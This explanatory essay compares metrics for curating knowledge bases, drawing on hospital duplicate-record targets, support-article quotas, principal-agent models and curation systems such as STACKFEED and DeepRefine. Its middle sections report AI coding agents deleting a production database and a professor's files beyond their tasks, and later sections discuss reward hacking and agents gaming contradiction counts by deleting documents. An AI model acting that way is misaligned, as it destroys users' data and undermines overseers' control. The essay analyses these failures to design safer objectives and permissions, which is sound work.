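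A duplicate can hide an allergy or a test result from a doctor, who may then repeat the test or choose the wrong treatment. An overlay can also hide one patient's information while giving another patient a history that isn't theirs. In a hypothetical case from AHIMA's *A Realistic Approach to Achieving a 1% Duplicate Record Error Rate*, Anne Anderson takes a COVID-19 test, and her positive result ends up in the file of Ann Andersen, whose date of birth has the same digits in a different order. Ann hears that she is infected although she never took a test. The laboratory tells Anne that it has sent her results to her healthcare provider, but the provider never calls, so she assumes she is well and keeps going to work.

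Estimates of the duplicate rate vary widely. *Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* puts duplicates at 5% to 10% of hospital records and attributes up to 92% of them to human error at registration. Electronic Health Reporter's *Overlays* cites an AHIMA figure of 8% to 12% and a survey average of 18%. There is much less evidence on how common overlays are, and AHIMA's guide to the 1% rate gives no estimate.

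Estimates of harm seldom separate the two errors. *Training and Tools Can Stop Duplicate Medical Records* cites an estimate by the ECRI Institute, a patient-safety organisation, that searches of hospital records misidentify 7% to 10% of patients and that 9% of those patients suffer an adverse event. Together, these figures imply harm to 0.6% to 0.9% of the patients whose records staff search for. Some of these errors involve no merge. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss physicians, 65 reports concerned selecting or handling the wrong patient's record, including one about a surgical consent form uploaded to another patient's file.

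### A target for only one of the errors

AHIMA encourages hospitals to bring their duplicate rate down to 1%, measure it every quarter and set "stretch goals". In its 2020 survey, 22% of respondents said they had reached 1% or less, and 29% didn't know their rate. AHIMA's guidance defines overlays and tells staff to put accuracy first when they merge records, but it sets no target for overlays.

AHIMA had already warned in 2009 that pressure to limit duplicates could lead to the "greater evil" of registering a patient under someone else's number, which combines two people's records. The warning comes from people who know the work, but it gives no figures on how often this happened and does not compare hospitals with and without a target for limiting duplicates.

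Even the duplicate rate depends on how duplicates are counted. The 2009 formula counts only the extra records, so 10,000 duplicate pairs in an index of 500,000 records give a rate of 2%. The later guidance gives an example with 5,000 pairs in an index of 100,000 records. It counts both records in each pair, divides 10,000 by 100,000 and reports the result as 1%. The correct result is 10%, and the older formula would give 5%. Hospitals also seem unsure how the rate is calculated. In a poll of health-records professionals reported in Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, 55% of respondents could state their organisation's duplicate rate, but only 42% knew what went into the numerator.

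AHIMA also recommends tracking how many new duplicates staff create per registration event. A hospital with 3,000 new duplicates and 200,000 events has a creation rate of 1.5%. In its earlier guidance, AHIMA accepts that organisations will define an event differently, depending on their software. If this hospital also counted 100,000 scheduling events, its rate would fall to 1% with no change in its records. The pump firm could similarly improve its consistency ratio by splitting up the holiday calendar.

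### How the matching threshold trades one error for the other

Matching software gives each pair of records a score for how likely they are to belong to the same person. In one simple scheme that AHIMA describes, a matching social security number might earn 40 points and a matching surname 25. The software automatically links pairs that score above a chosen threshold.

Real duplicates often contain typing errors, so a strict matching threshold misses them. In one AHIMA example, a user searches for Erin Marie Kotnica, born on 18 August 1965, but the right record lists Aaron Marie Skotnica, born on 13 August 1956. Software that accepts this many differences is also more likely to link the records of twins, or of two cousins who share a name.

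Suppose a hospital has 20,000 records, of which 1,000 are duplicates. Its software finds 2,000 suspicious pairs, and no record appears in more than one of them. These numbers are invented:

| Match score | Pairs from the same patient | Pairs from different patients |
|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 600 | 2 |
| 80 to 89 | 250 | 18 |
| 70 to 79 | 100 | 80 |
| Below 70 | 50 | 900 |

The hospital then chooses which pairs to merge automatically:

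| Pairs merged | Duplicates left | Duplicate rate | Overlays created |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 90 and above | 400 | 2.1% | 2 |
| 80 and above | 150 | 0.8% | 20 |
| 70 and above | 50 | 0.3% | 100 |
| All | 0 | 0% | 1,000 |

To meet a 1% target by automatic merging alone, the hospital has to lower the threshold from 90 to 80. This removes 250 duplicates and creates 18 overlays, which is worthwhile if an overlay does less than about 14 times as much harm as a duplicate (250/18). Lowering it to 70 removes another 100 duplicates but creates 80 overlays, which is worthwhile only if an overlay does less than 1.25 times as much harm. Judged by the duplicate rate alone, both changes are improvements, and so is the last row, where the hospital has combined the records of 1,000 pairs of different patients.

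Human review can ease this trade-off. AHIMA advises staff to check pairs below the automatic threshold and a sample of those above it. If the software merges only pairs scoring 90 or more and staff correctly judge the 448 pairs between 70 and 89, the hospital ends up with 50 duplicates and 2 overlays. That meets the target, but staff have to review all those pairs. In AHIMA's 2020 survey, 27% of respondents named a lack of resources to correct duplicates as a challenge. Better matching also helps. For example, software can give less weight to a match on a common surname, which can prevent some overlays without missing as many duplicates.

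AHIMA's formula counts only duplicates that staff have confirmed, so merging two different patients' records does not by itself improve the score. Overlays increase because a lower threshold produces more wrong merges along with more correct ones. The pump firm counts any two sufficiently similar texts as duplicates, so wrongly merging its two maintenance guides would directly improve its score. A hospital that reported unconfirmed matches would have the same problem.

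Matching documents is probably harder than matching patient records. Two patient records either belong to the same person or they don't, and the hospital can often ask the patient. Two documents can share nine paragraphs and differ in the tenth, so neither "duplicate" nor "distinct" is quite right. In both settings, though, a wrong merge is usually harder to undo than a duplicate. Staff can join two intact files at any time, but to separate a combined file they must work out which patient each entry describes.

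### Targets for articles in customer support

Some customer-support teams use Knowledge-Centered Service (KCS), a method in which staff reuse, correct and write help articles as they solve customers' problems. The Consortium for Service Innovation, the non-profit association that developed KCS, now calls it Knowledge-Centered Success, which is also the title of its current guide (2027).

The Consortium for Service Innovation firmly opposes targets for how many articles people write, edit or use. Its *Technique 7.1* distinguishes these activities from outcomes, such as articles that the intended readers can find and use. If managers ask everyone for ten articles a month, they will get them, often in the last few days of the month, and some will contain little more than "fixed customer problem". The Consortium considers such articles worse than a waste of time because they damage the knowledge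 base for everyone else.

The Consortium for Service Innovation's *Assess Value* reports that many early adopters of KCS set goals of this kind. Staff may have met the goals, but they also created invalid and duplicate articles, according to the Consortium's *Technique 7.2*.

The guidance treats the link rate the same way. This rate is the share of suitable support cases to which staff attach an article, so someone who closes ten cases, reusing six articles and writing two new ones, has a link rate of 80%. The Consortium considers 60% to 80% healthy for an organisation, and finds the rate useful for noticing who isn't using the knowledge base. But it warns that the rate stops being useful for this once managers set a goal for it, or even focus on the number when they talk to staff.

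Hector and Kim, two invented employees, both have high link rates, but Hector's articles meet 98% of a quality checklist and Kim's meet 75.3%. Kim also seldom reuses other people's articles, and many of her own are duplicates. She might have a good explanation, since someone who supports a new product has few existing articles to reuse. The Consortium therefore wants managers to combine several measures with knowledge of each person's job.

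The Consortium bases its advice on more than thirty years of its members' experience, mostly in customer support and internal help desks, rather than on a comparison of teams with and without targets. The figures for Hector and Kim are teaching material. The Consortium also certifies people in KCS, so it isn't a disinterested judge of the method. An anecdote from outside the Consortium also supports its advice. A writer on Microsoft's developer blog recalls colleagues who judged their blogs by the number of posts per month. When they fell behind, they could fill the quota with short posts pointing readers to an existing support article.

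All of these targets rewarded adding material, so the harm they caused was clutter. A target for fewer contradictions or duplicates instead rewards removing material. The support teams' experience gives some reason to expect that people will work toward whatever target their managers set, but it includes no example of staff deleting good articles to meet one.

The Consortium also says more generally that a measure that is easy to take and easy to manipulate is probably an activity, and that managers shouldn't set a goal for it. A raw contradiction count fits this description, since software can produce it in minutes and one deletion can lower it. A confirmed duplicate rate, like AHIMA's, is harder to manipulate because people have to examine each pair. But if the team responsible for the rate also confirms the duplicates, it can improve the rate by confirming fewer pairs.

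### Two agents that deleted files

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 an AI agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, where developers test changes away from the live system. When it found login credentials that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider.

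The agent had found an access token, a kind of digital key, in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also let its holder delete live data. Crane writes that he didn't know this and that Railway gave no warning. Railway's system carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but this written rule didn't prevent the deletion.

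PocketOS lost its backups along with its live database because Railway stored both on the same volume. At first, the newest copy Crane could recover was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane restored the old copy and helped the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could retrieve the rest. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* reports that the data was eventually recovered.

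In the second case, the editing task was much more ordinary. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, was using Claude to renumber pages. Tom's Hardware reported on 6 November 2026 that Claude deleted a year of his lecture notes on constitutional law and his current syllabus (*Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*). The agent evidently could delete files, which renumbering pages shouldn't require. Baude later recovered the files through Dropbox, an online storage service, and published the story as a warning to others.

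### Causes and frequency

Nobody has shown that either incident was metric gaming. Neither account mentions a score that improved when the files disappeared or an instruction to reduce a count. Of the four causes of harm described earlier (training, instruction, selection and plain error), plain error fits best, but the accounts don't rule out some influence from the models' training.

The agents' own explanations don't establish why they deleted the data. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. Claude told Baude that it had deleted his files through its "own carelessness", an explanation that would fit almost any accidental deletion. A language model composes such answers after the event, and they can be plausible without describing what produced the action. The Verge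 similarly advises caution about the details of the PocketOS case, because some of them come from the chatbot.

An engineer can still check parts of such an explanation. For example, a log could show that the PocketOS agent never opened Railway's documentation before it acted, though not that it "guessed". To investigate the cause, the engineer could recreate the original situation and run the agent many times, changing one thing at a time, such as the mismatched credentials or the wording of the instructions.

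The two cases also can't be used to estimate how often agents destroy files, because people publish dramatic losses and have little reason to write about sessions in which nothing went wrong. Crane was an angry customer who had already contacted lawyers when he gave his account, and he mostly blames Cursor and Railway. His account may still be accurate, but both companies might describe the events differently.

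Public reports probably miss the losses that matter most for document curation. Crane and Baude could hardly overlook a missing database or a missing year of notes, but if an agent deleted one engineer's note about a restart temperature, the firm might never notice. Hospitals have the same problem with overlays, which often go unnoticed until one causes an adverse event, a privacy violation or a billing error, according to Electronic Health Reporter.

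Measuring an error rate requires looking for errors that nobody has reported. In a hospital study, *4294 Patient Matching Errors and Associated Safety Events*, Greer (2020) ran a separate matching process outside the hospital's record system to flag erroneous records. The next steps were to count the reported safety events that involved a flagged patient, and to read the full records of patients at higher risk, because staff don't report every event. An organisation with a curation agent could similarly draw a random sample of the agent's edits and ask people who know the subject to compare the text before and after.

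### What the permissions allowed

After his loss, Crane wants access tokens that work only for a stated purpose, confirmation steps that an agent can't complete by itself, and backups stored apart from the data they protect. He also argues that instructions to a model are only advice, so the surrounding systems have to enforce the limits. The incident supports this argument, since the agent had a rule against destructive commands and the deletion still went through.

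A token restricted to web domains would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, because the agent's task had nothing to do with deleting live data. A curation agent is harder to restrict this way because its work resembles Baude's task, in which the agent needed access to the files it destroyed. Withholding permission to delete would stop a curation agent from deleting whole files, but it could still empty a page by editing it, so the organisation also needs to keep the earlier text somewhere the agent can't change it.

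## Which objective tracks accurate, usable knowledge

Permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but the organisation still has to decide what to reward. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines this problem for human employees whose jobs include several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying for the measured tasks draws employees' attention away from the others. In 1989, for example, a teacher in South Carolina gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. A fixed wage can therefore be the best contract, even when employees respond strongly to bonuses and the employer can measure some of their work well.

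### The angle between a measure and its purpose

In a simple version of this model, a single angle determines how useful a measure can be. Budde (2006) derives this result in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* and credits the underlying formula to Feltham and Xie (1994).

The agent decides how much of each action to take, and the list a records these amounts. The list v gives the value to the organisation of one unit of each action, and the list m gives the change in the measure from one unit of each action. The total value, v·a, is the sum of each amount multiplied by its value. Measured performance, m·a, is calculated the same way. The agent's cost is ½|a|², half the sum of the squared amounts, so each extra unit of an action costs more than the one before. The organisation pays the agent s for each point of measured performance.

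1. The agent chooses a to maximise s(m·a) − ½|a|². Its best choice is a = sm, so it takes each action in proportion to the action's effect on the measure.
2. The surplus is the value of the work minus its cost, which is now s(v·m) − ½s²|m|². The payment drops out because the organisation loses what the agent gains.
3. The surplus is largest when s = (v·m)/|m|², and it then equals ½(v·m)²/|m|².
4. If θ is the angle between v and m, then v·m = |v||m|cos θ. Substituting this gives a surplus of ½|v|²cos²θ.

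An organisation that could dictate every action would choose a = v and get ½|v|². By rewarding the measure, it can therefore get a fraction cos²θ of that value, which is all of it at 0° and none of it at 90°.

Suppose a curation agent can fix a contradiction, which is worth 1 to the firm, or delete a document to clear one, which is worth −1. Both actions lower the contradiction count by one, so v = (1, −1) and m = (1, 1). Then v·m = 0, the angle is 90° and the best reward strength is zero. The result changes if the firm subtracts a charge from the agent's score for every deletion:

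| Charge per deletion | Measure m | Angle | Best reward strength | Share of ideal surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 90° | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | 72° | 0.4 | 10% |
| 1 | (1, 0) | 45° | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0° | 1 | 100% |

The last row assumes that the agent can restore documents that somebody wrongly removed. If it can't, the best it can do is fix contradictions and delete nothing, and a charge of 1 is enough to produce that behaviour. Without a charge, the best reward strength is still zero.

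Deleting a document is usually much easier than fixing a contradiction. Budde shows that the angle then depends on effort as well as values. If a deletion takes the agent a quarter as much effort as a fix, the agent makes four deletions for every fix. The adjusted angle is then about 127°, and any positive reward does net harm.

The value of −1 is an assumption, and a real firm could estimate the average value of a deletion only by checking what the agent deleted. If nine deletions in ten remove clutter and are worth 0.1 each, while the tenth removes something important and is worth −5, the average is −0.41. With equal costs, the best reward in the model is then weak, at about 0.3, and gets the firm 15% of the ideal surplus.

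The angle doesn't cover random error. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two properties, distortion and risk. The angle represents distortion, while risk comes from noise, which makes pay uncertain for a risk-averse employee. An AI agent isn't paid, but a noisy score can still lead a firm to pick the wrong version of an agent.

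### What reward strength means for an AI agent

For an AI agent, the equivalent of s is how strongly training, instructions or selection push its behaviour towards the score. When this strength is zero, nobody trains, instructs or selects the agent by its contradiction count, but the firm can still use the count to find documents that somebody should read.

Wang and Huang (2026) adapt the economic model to AI agents in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They assume that good work has several dimensions, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the agent has limited resources and responds to the evaluation. From these assumptions they prove that the agent puts too little effort into the dimensions the evaluation leaves out.

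Suppose a firm cares equally about clearing contradictions and preserving correct minority positions, but scores only the first. Suppose also that the agent gives equal weight to the score and the firm's real goals, and that quality on each task rises with the square root of effort. Clearing contradictions then carries twice the weight of preserving minority positions, because it counts toward both the score and the goals. The agent spends 80% of its effort on contradictions and 20% on minority positions, although an even split would serve the firm best.

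The proof assumes that the score has some influence, but nobody has measured how much it influences a curation agent. Wang and Huang suggest estimating this by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. Their model assumes that more effort can only improve the work, so it predicts neglect but cannot represent an agent that destroys a document to raise the score. The simpler model with a value of −1 covers that case.

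### Seven questions for the pump firm

The pump firm can compare objectives by checking which questions its staff can still answer after an edit. For example, it could ask seven questions about three edited versions of its knowledge base.

In the first version, the agent deleted A, E and G. In the second, it merged all the refund policies into one with A's 30-day limit, told technicians to restart the pump "at a suitable temperature", and kept a single maintenance guide with F's torque value. In the third, it deleted nothing and labelled each document with its scope and status. These labels mark the two restart temperatures as disputed, which is the correct response until somebody investigates.

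| Question | A, E and G deleted | Merged | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current global refund period | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Refund period in country X | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Global refund period in 2023 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Safe restart temperature | Wrong | Wrong | Reported as disputed |
| Torque for F's pump | Right | Right | Right |
| Torque for G's pump | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
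| Holidays | Right | Right | Right |
| **Right answers** | **4** | **3** | **6, plus the dispute** |
| **Contradictions flagged** | **0** | **0** | **4** |

"Wrong" includes cases where staff find no answer. The labelled version still has four flags because the firm's detector ignores scope.

### Contradictions plus a charge for lost information

The smallest change to the firm's current metric is to add a penalty for what an edit removes, following the trade-off that Grant and Hunter proposed. The new score could be K + cL, where K is the number of flagged contradictions, L is how many of the seven questions staff can no longer answer correctly, and c is the penalty for each of those questions. A lower score is better.

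| Version | K | L | Penalty, c = 1 | Penalty, c = 1.5 | Penalty, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Only A deleted | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |
| A, E and G deleted | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 9 |
| Merged | 0 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| Labelled | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A deletion penalty of 1.5 prevents the three-document deletion, but the agent still gains by deleting A, the current refund policy, because that one deletion clears two flags. The penalty must exceed 2 to protect A, and it would have to exceed 10 to protect a document with ten false flags.

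Even a high charge gives the agent no reason to do the useful work of labelling, which scores the same as leaving the documents alone. If the detector read the labels, the only remaining conflict would be the restart temperature, so the labelled version would have a penalty of 1 and beat every other version in the table.

A firm could count lost text or lost claims automatically, without anyone writing the questions needed to count lost answers, but this would penalize the agent for good corrections. If an inquiry confirmed 60 °C, correcting the runbook would remove the claim "80 °C", and that removal would count as a loss.

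An agent could also keep a claim but put it where staff are unlikely to find it. If it moved the engineer's note to the end of a long archive file, a program that searched the whole collection for "60 °C" would still find it, but a technician using ordinary search might never see it. The check should therefore use the same search tool as the staff, with a realistic limit on effort. Pan and Yu gave their answering agent a fixed number of actions for each question. Each search returned five documents and each further page required another action, so listing the 29 residents of one city took six actions without an index and one with it.

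### Accuracy of answers after an edit

A firm can reward correct answers directly instead of counting contradictions. A model answers a set of questions from the edited knowledge base, and the score is the average match between its answers and the correct ones.

In STACKFEED, the system built by Gupta and colleagues, a language model called the critic attributes the answering model's mistakes to particular documents. The critic groups similar mistakes and sends instructions to a separate editing agent for each document. The system then reruns the questions to score the edited documents. It relies on an expert to supply the correct answers and to recognise when the fault lies in the documents rather than in the search tool or the answering model.

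Besides the news articles described earlier, the researchers tested STACKFEED on documentation for two rare programming languages, Ring and Pony, and for altered versions of two software libraries. For comparison, they let separate agents edit each document without a shared critic. The accuracy figures are for questions that the editing agents never saw.

| Documentation | Training questions | Test questions | Accuracy before | Separate agents | STACKFEED |
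|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 26 | 39 | 30.8% | 33.3% | 36.8% |
| Pony | 31 | 45 | 30.0% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| SciPy | 22 | 98 | 52.0% | 53.4% | 59.4% |
| TensorFlow | 9 | 26 | 28.9% | 47.8% | 53.8% |

Accuracy rose in every test, but the tests were small. On TensorFlow, the gain was six or seven more questions answered correctly, and the simpler method achieved most of it. The answers were also unusually easy to check because a computer can run the code, which isn't possible with something like a refund policy.

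DeepRefine, by Huang and colleagues, uses answers to train the editing model itself. The model first judges whether the facts that a search returns are enough to answer a question. If they aren't, it follows links to related facts, works out what is missing, wrong or ambiguous, and edits the knowledge base. Its reward is called Gain Beyond Draft:

GBD(q) = F1(answer after the edit, correct answer) − F1(answer before the edit, correct answer)

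Here F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. If the correct answer is "30 days" and the model answers "14 days", one of the two words matches and F1 is 0.5, even though a customer would consider the answer wrong. An edit that leads the model to answer "30 days" raises F1 to 1 and earns a reward of 0.5. Deleting document A could lower F1 from 1 to 0.5 and earn a reward of −0.5.

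Subtracting the earlier score denies the agent credit for questions the model could already answer. It also gives the agent a safe option, because making no edit earns zero. Early in training, the models learned to judge more questions answerable and so avoided edits that might lose points. Huang and colleagues describe this as a kind of reward hacking. With more training, the models went back to longer diagnoses and earned higher rewards.

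The researchers tested the trained DeepRefine models on five sets of questions, using several search methods. On the basic knowledge bases, the larger model raised average F1 (out of 100) from 30.8 to 34.9 with one method that searches linked facts, and from 33.0 to 38.6 with another. Two methods that return the original text gained only 1.1 and 1.4 points, because DeepRefine edits only the links. Training with the reward accounts for only part of the improvement. Across the two methods that search linked facts, F1 averaged 31.9 before any edits, 35.5 after edits by the untrained model and 36.7 after edits by the trained one.

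Training on answers also helped with duplicates, even though the training didn't count them. The researchers added redundant or ambiguous facts to 167 small knowledge bases, choosing cases where this made an answer worse. The untrained model improved performance by about 0.6%, compared with about 6% for the trained models.

### What the training questions leave out

An agent rewarded for answers has no incentive to preserve facts that the questions don't cover. Huang and colleagues trained on a separate small knowledge base for each question because each training step needed about a thousand edited copies, and copying a large knowledge base that often would have crashed their system. This made the problem easier to overlook, since the reward could reflect harm only to that question's answer. To prevent such damage, they rely partly on a prompt that tells the model in capital letters not to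 delete irrelevant facts.

One of their examples shows a similar problem with additions. To answer a question about the population of Nanjing in 2010, the model inserted population figures for nine places. A reward based on that question would have been the same whether the other eight figures were right or wrong.

The answering model may also already know the answer. Pan and Yu report that GPT-5 mini can answer questions like those in HotpotQA, a public question set based on Wikipedia, almost perfectly without any documents, so a test with such questions could not detect even the deletion of the entire knowledge base.

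Models sometimes keep giving an answer after its source is removed. In an example from *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), one document names the founder of a museum and another gives her birthplace. After the researchers removed the second document, one system still named the birthplace and cited the first document. A second system, whose training included no such edits, correctly replied that the evidence didn't give a birthplace. Across several kinds of edit that changed the meaning, the second system responded correctly 69.4% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the first. A firm should therefore require each answer to cite a document, and check that the document supports the answer.

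Weighting questions by how often people ask them can also hide a loss. Suppose the pump firm's staff ask 100 questions in a month: 70 about the current global refund period, 10 about holidays, 8 about the torque for F's pump, 4 about refunds in country X, 4 about the restart temperature, 3 about G's torque and 1 about refunds in 2023. The merged version answers 88 correctly, but only on three of the seven topics. A manager who sampled questions from the log would conclude that the merge had gone well.

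### Held-out questions for rare, historical, local and disputed matters

The curation agent never sees held-out questions, so it can't write documents to answer them. But a random sample from the query log would still consist mostly of common questions, so the firm should sort its questions into groups and report each group's score separately.

| Group | Pump firm's questions | A, E and G deleted | Merged | Labelled |
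|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Global refund, F's torque, holidays | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Local | Country X refund | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Historical | 2023 refund | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Rare | G's torque | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Disputed | Restart temperature | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

The merged version gets every everyday question right and all the other questions wrong. If the firm rejects any edit that lowers a group's score by more than a small margin, the agent can't make up for losing country X's policy by improving the holiday calendar.

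The correct answer to a disputed question is that the documents disagree. An agent could exploit this rule by marking everything as disputed, so the test also needs settled questions, where "disputed" is wrong, and questions the documents can't answer, where the model should say that they can't.

Held-out questions can closely resemble the training questions. Huang and colleagues let DeepRefine edit one knowledge base using 446 of 1,000 questions, then tested it on the other 554. With the larger model, F1 rose from 32.5 to 34.5 with one search method and from 42.6 to 44.1 with another. F1 rose more on a second collection, from 13.5 to 18.1 and from 16.8 to 22.6. But the researchers had chosen the editing questions to cover as many facts as possible, so the test questions probably concerned many of the same facts.

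Pan and Yu's results, described earlier, show how much this overlap matters. Answers to new questions improved when training had covered both of the people or places mentioned, but not when it had covered neither. F1 (out of 1) rose by 0.059 when training had covered one of them, and by 0.294 on the training questions themselves. Only the gain on the training questions was statistically significant on both the researchers' own collection and one from an independent question generator. A firm that wants to assess its whole knowledge base should therefore hold out entire topics from training, such as one country's policies.

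Testing answers can also reveal harm that nobody would notice by reading the edits. In an early trial by Pan and Yu, an agent without a rule against unnecessary additions made a well-organised collection five times larger. Each edit looked constructive, but the answering agent's F1 fell by 17 points on a 100-point scale.

A firm can spoil a held-out test by using it repeatedly. Suppose it compares ten agents on 100 questions, and each agent has a true accuracy of 80%. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 86% on average by luck alone. If the firm then revises that agent against the same questions, it is in effect training on the test. Pan and Yu avoided this by tracking progress with one set of 30 questions and using their final test sets only once.

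### Outcomes for staff and customers

People act on the answers they get, so a firm could base the reward on the outcomes. It might count customers who contact support again about the same problem, refunds that staff have to correct, or pumps that fail after a restart.

*Help Without Being Asked* (2026) describes a support system in which a language model compares the system's answer to a question with what people later concluded in the conversation. If the two agree, or nobody mentions the question again, the model keeps the document behind the answer. If they differ slightly, it works out the different circumstances and rewrites the document to be more precise. If they differ greatly and the document doesn't suit the question, the model can delete the document.

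The instruction to look for different circumstances would help with the two refund policies, because the model could add the country each applies to. The other two rules are riskier. The system treats it as a success when a person stops discussing a question, but that person may have given up. A document that doesn't suit one question may also be the right source for another. If a customer in country X received the global policy by mistake, improving the search would fix the problem, while deleting the policy would harm everyone else.

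Some outcome measures can improve when information is wrong. If the pump firm judged its agent by the total refunds paid, deleting A would look like an improvement, since customers who read "14 days" would not claim a refund on day 20. Fewer support calls could mean customers can't find the telephone number. The firm therefore needs to count harm to customers as well as its own costs.

Outcomes also have many causes, including new products and staff turnover. To isolate the effect of an edit, the firm could randomly assign half its support cases to staff using the edited knowledge base and half to staff using the original. Suppose 10% of cases normally reopen and the edits reduce this to 9%. The firm would need about 13,500 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. At 1,000 cases a week, the trial would take 27 weeks, and a question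 about refunds in 2023 might not come up in that time.

### Who writes the questions

Whoever writes the questions decides what the agent has a reason to preserve. If the team that runs the agent writes them, it can leave out topics the agent handles badly. Head office may forget to ask about country X, and the runbook's author has no reason to ask about the engineer's note.

*Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007) analyses a similar choice, in which an employer with a misleading free measure can either invest in better measures centrally or hire a supervisor to evaluate the work. The supervisor may know more, but the employer can't observe how hard the supervisor works, which creates a second incentive problem. In this model, hiring a supervisor is generally better when the free measure is badly aligned and the supervisor's evaluation is precise enough.

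A contradiction count is free but tracks accurate, usable knowledge poorly, so the result favours asking people who know the subject, such as field engineers and the country offices. The result comes from a theoretical model with one employee and one supervisor, but the risk it identifies is real. A question writer who earns more when the agent does well has a reason to write easy questions, so the firm should pay for question writing regardless of the agent's score.

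Authors could also protect their own documents, even wrong ones, by submitting questions about them. The firm can let anyone propose a question but have somebody else check the answer against evidence. Every answer needs a date, because when the policy changes, "30 days" becomes wrong for current purchases but stays right for earlier ones. An automatic judge can help mark the answers, but people should check a sample, since such judges can accept a fluent wrong answer.

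Adding questions on one topic can pull effort away from others. Thiele describes how a business school in Rochester changed its evaluations and rewards in the early 1990s to improve teaching. Teaching improved significantly, but research output declined.

### Uses that nobody foresaw

No set of questions covers everything people will want from a knowledge base. For example, few people would write a question about how refunds worked in 2023 until a customer disputed a purchase from that year.

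The firm can rely less on foresight by drawing random passages from a copy made before the edits and writing a question about each. If an agent has destroyed 5% of the claims, 59 such questions have a 95% chance of including at least one about a destroyed claim. This works poorly for small losses. If the agent removed 20 claims out of 10,000, even 200 questions would have only a 33% chance of covering any of them.

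Asking about the documents that the agent changed is much more efficient. If 20 of its 100 edits were harmful, a random sample of ten edits would have a 90% chance of including at least one harmful edit. Each question should come from the text before the edit, because a question based on the new text can't reveal what the edit removed.

Testing still can't show that a deleted passage will never be useful, so the firm should keep the old text recoverable. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat restrictions as a substitute for incentives when work is hard to measure. They find, for example, that an employer should restrict employees' outside activities most when it can't measure their main work well. By the same reasoning, a firm that can't tell whether a deletion was harmless shouldn't let the agent delete text.

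### Cost and division of work

Writing good questions takes more time than counting contradictions. If an expert needs 15 minutes to write and check each question, 200 questions take 50 hours, and some will need revision whenever a policy changes.

Pan and Yu calculate how many questions it takes for curation to pay for itself by dividing its cost by the saving per question. If curation costs £400 and saves staff 20 pence per question, it breaks even after 2,000 questions. The formula leaves out harm from wrong answers. If a wrong answer about a restart temperature costs £5,000, one extra mistake of this kind per 25,000 questions cancels the whole saving. A firm should therefore spend most of its testing budget on topics where errors are expensive, even if few people ask about them.

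Not every curation task needs such laborious tests. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and the remaining tasks in another, and attach strong incentives only to the first. One agent could remove word-for-word copies and repair broken links, and be scored on how many it handles correctly, because a program can verify both. A second agent could find and label disagreements and propose merges, but it would have no target for how many disagreements it resolves and no permission to carry out the merges. The people responsible for the documents would decide on each proposal, and the firm could check the result with held-out questions.

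## Systems that label conflicts instead of erasing them

A firm that keeps old text recoverable still has to decide what readers see and who can change it. Several recent systems for AI agents' memories use labels or links instead of deletion. If the storage software gives an agent no way to erase a claim, the claim survives even when erasing it would raise the agent's reward. The runbook (document D, restart at 80 °C) and the engineer's note (document E, 60 °C) are a good test of such systems, because nobody has established which is right. Applying these systems to the pump firm involves some guesswork, because their developers didn't design them for company archives.

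### Keeping the losing claim

*LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared memory for groups of AI agents. Each item's status is proposed, confirmed, contested or superseded. Programmed checks catch mechanical conflicts, such as two plans that need the same resource at the same time, and a language model handles the remaining conflicts of meaning.

The version of LatticeMind that tracks software projects scores competing claims by their evidence. A reading from a configuration file gets 45 points, an observation of a running system gets 40, and a person's note gets 12. A claim that comes with a recorded code change gets another 40. The newer claim wins a tie, and a language model decides only if recency doesn't break the tie.

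Suppose the pump firm stores its runbook like a configuration file under version control. The runbook then scores 85 and the engineer's note 12. If the note arrives second, LatticeMind keeps it, marks it as contested and lists it in the summary that agents read, so a technician could learn of the dispute. If the note was there first, the higher-scoring runbook supersedes it. The superseded status is final, so if an inquiry later confirmed 60 °C, somebody would have to enter it as a new claim.

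By contrast, the user-memory system in *NeuSymMS* (Sultan, Thuraisamy and Rajaratnam, 2026) keeps the latest value and retracts the old one when a relation allows only one value, such as a person's employer. Under this rule, agents would see only the restart temperature that arrived last. The old value probably survives, because the database can deactivate facts reversibly, but agents load only active facts.

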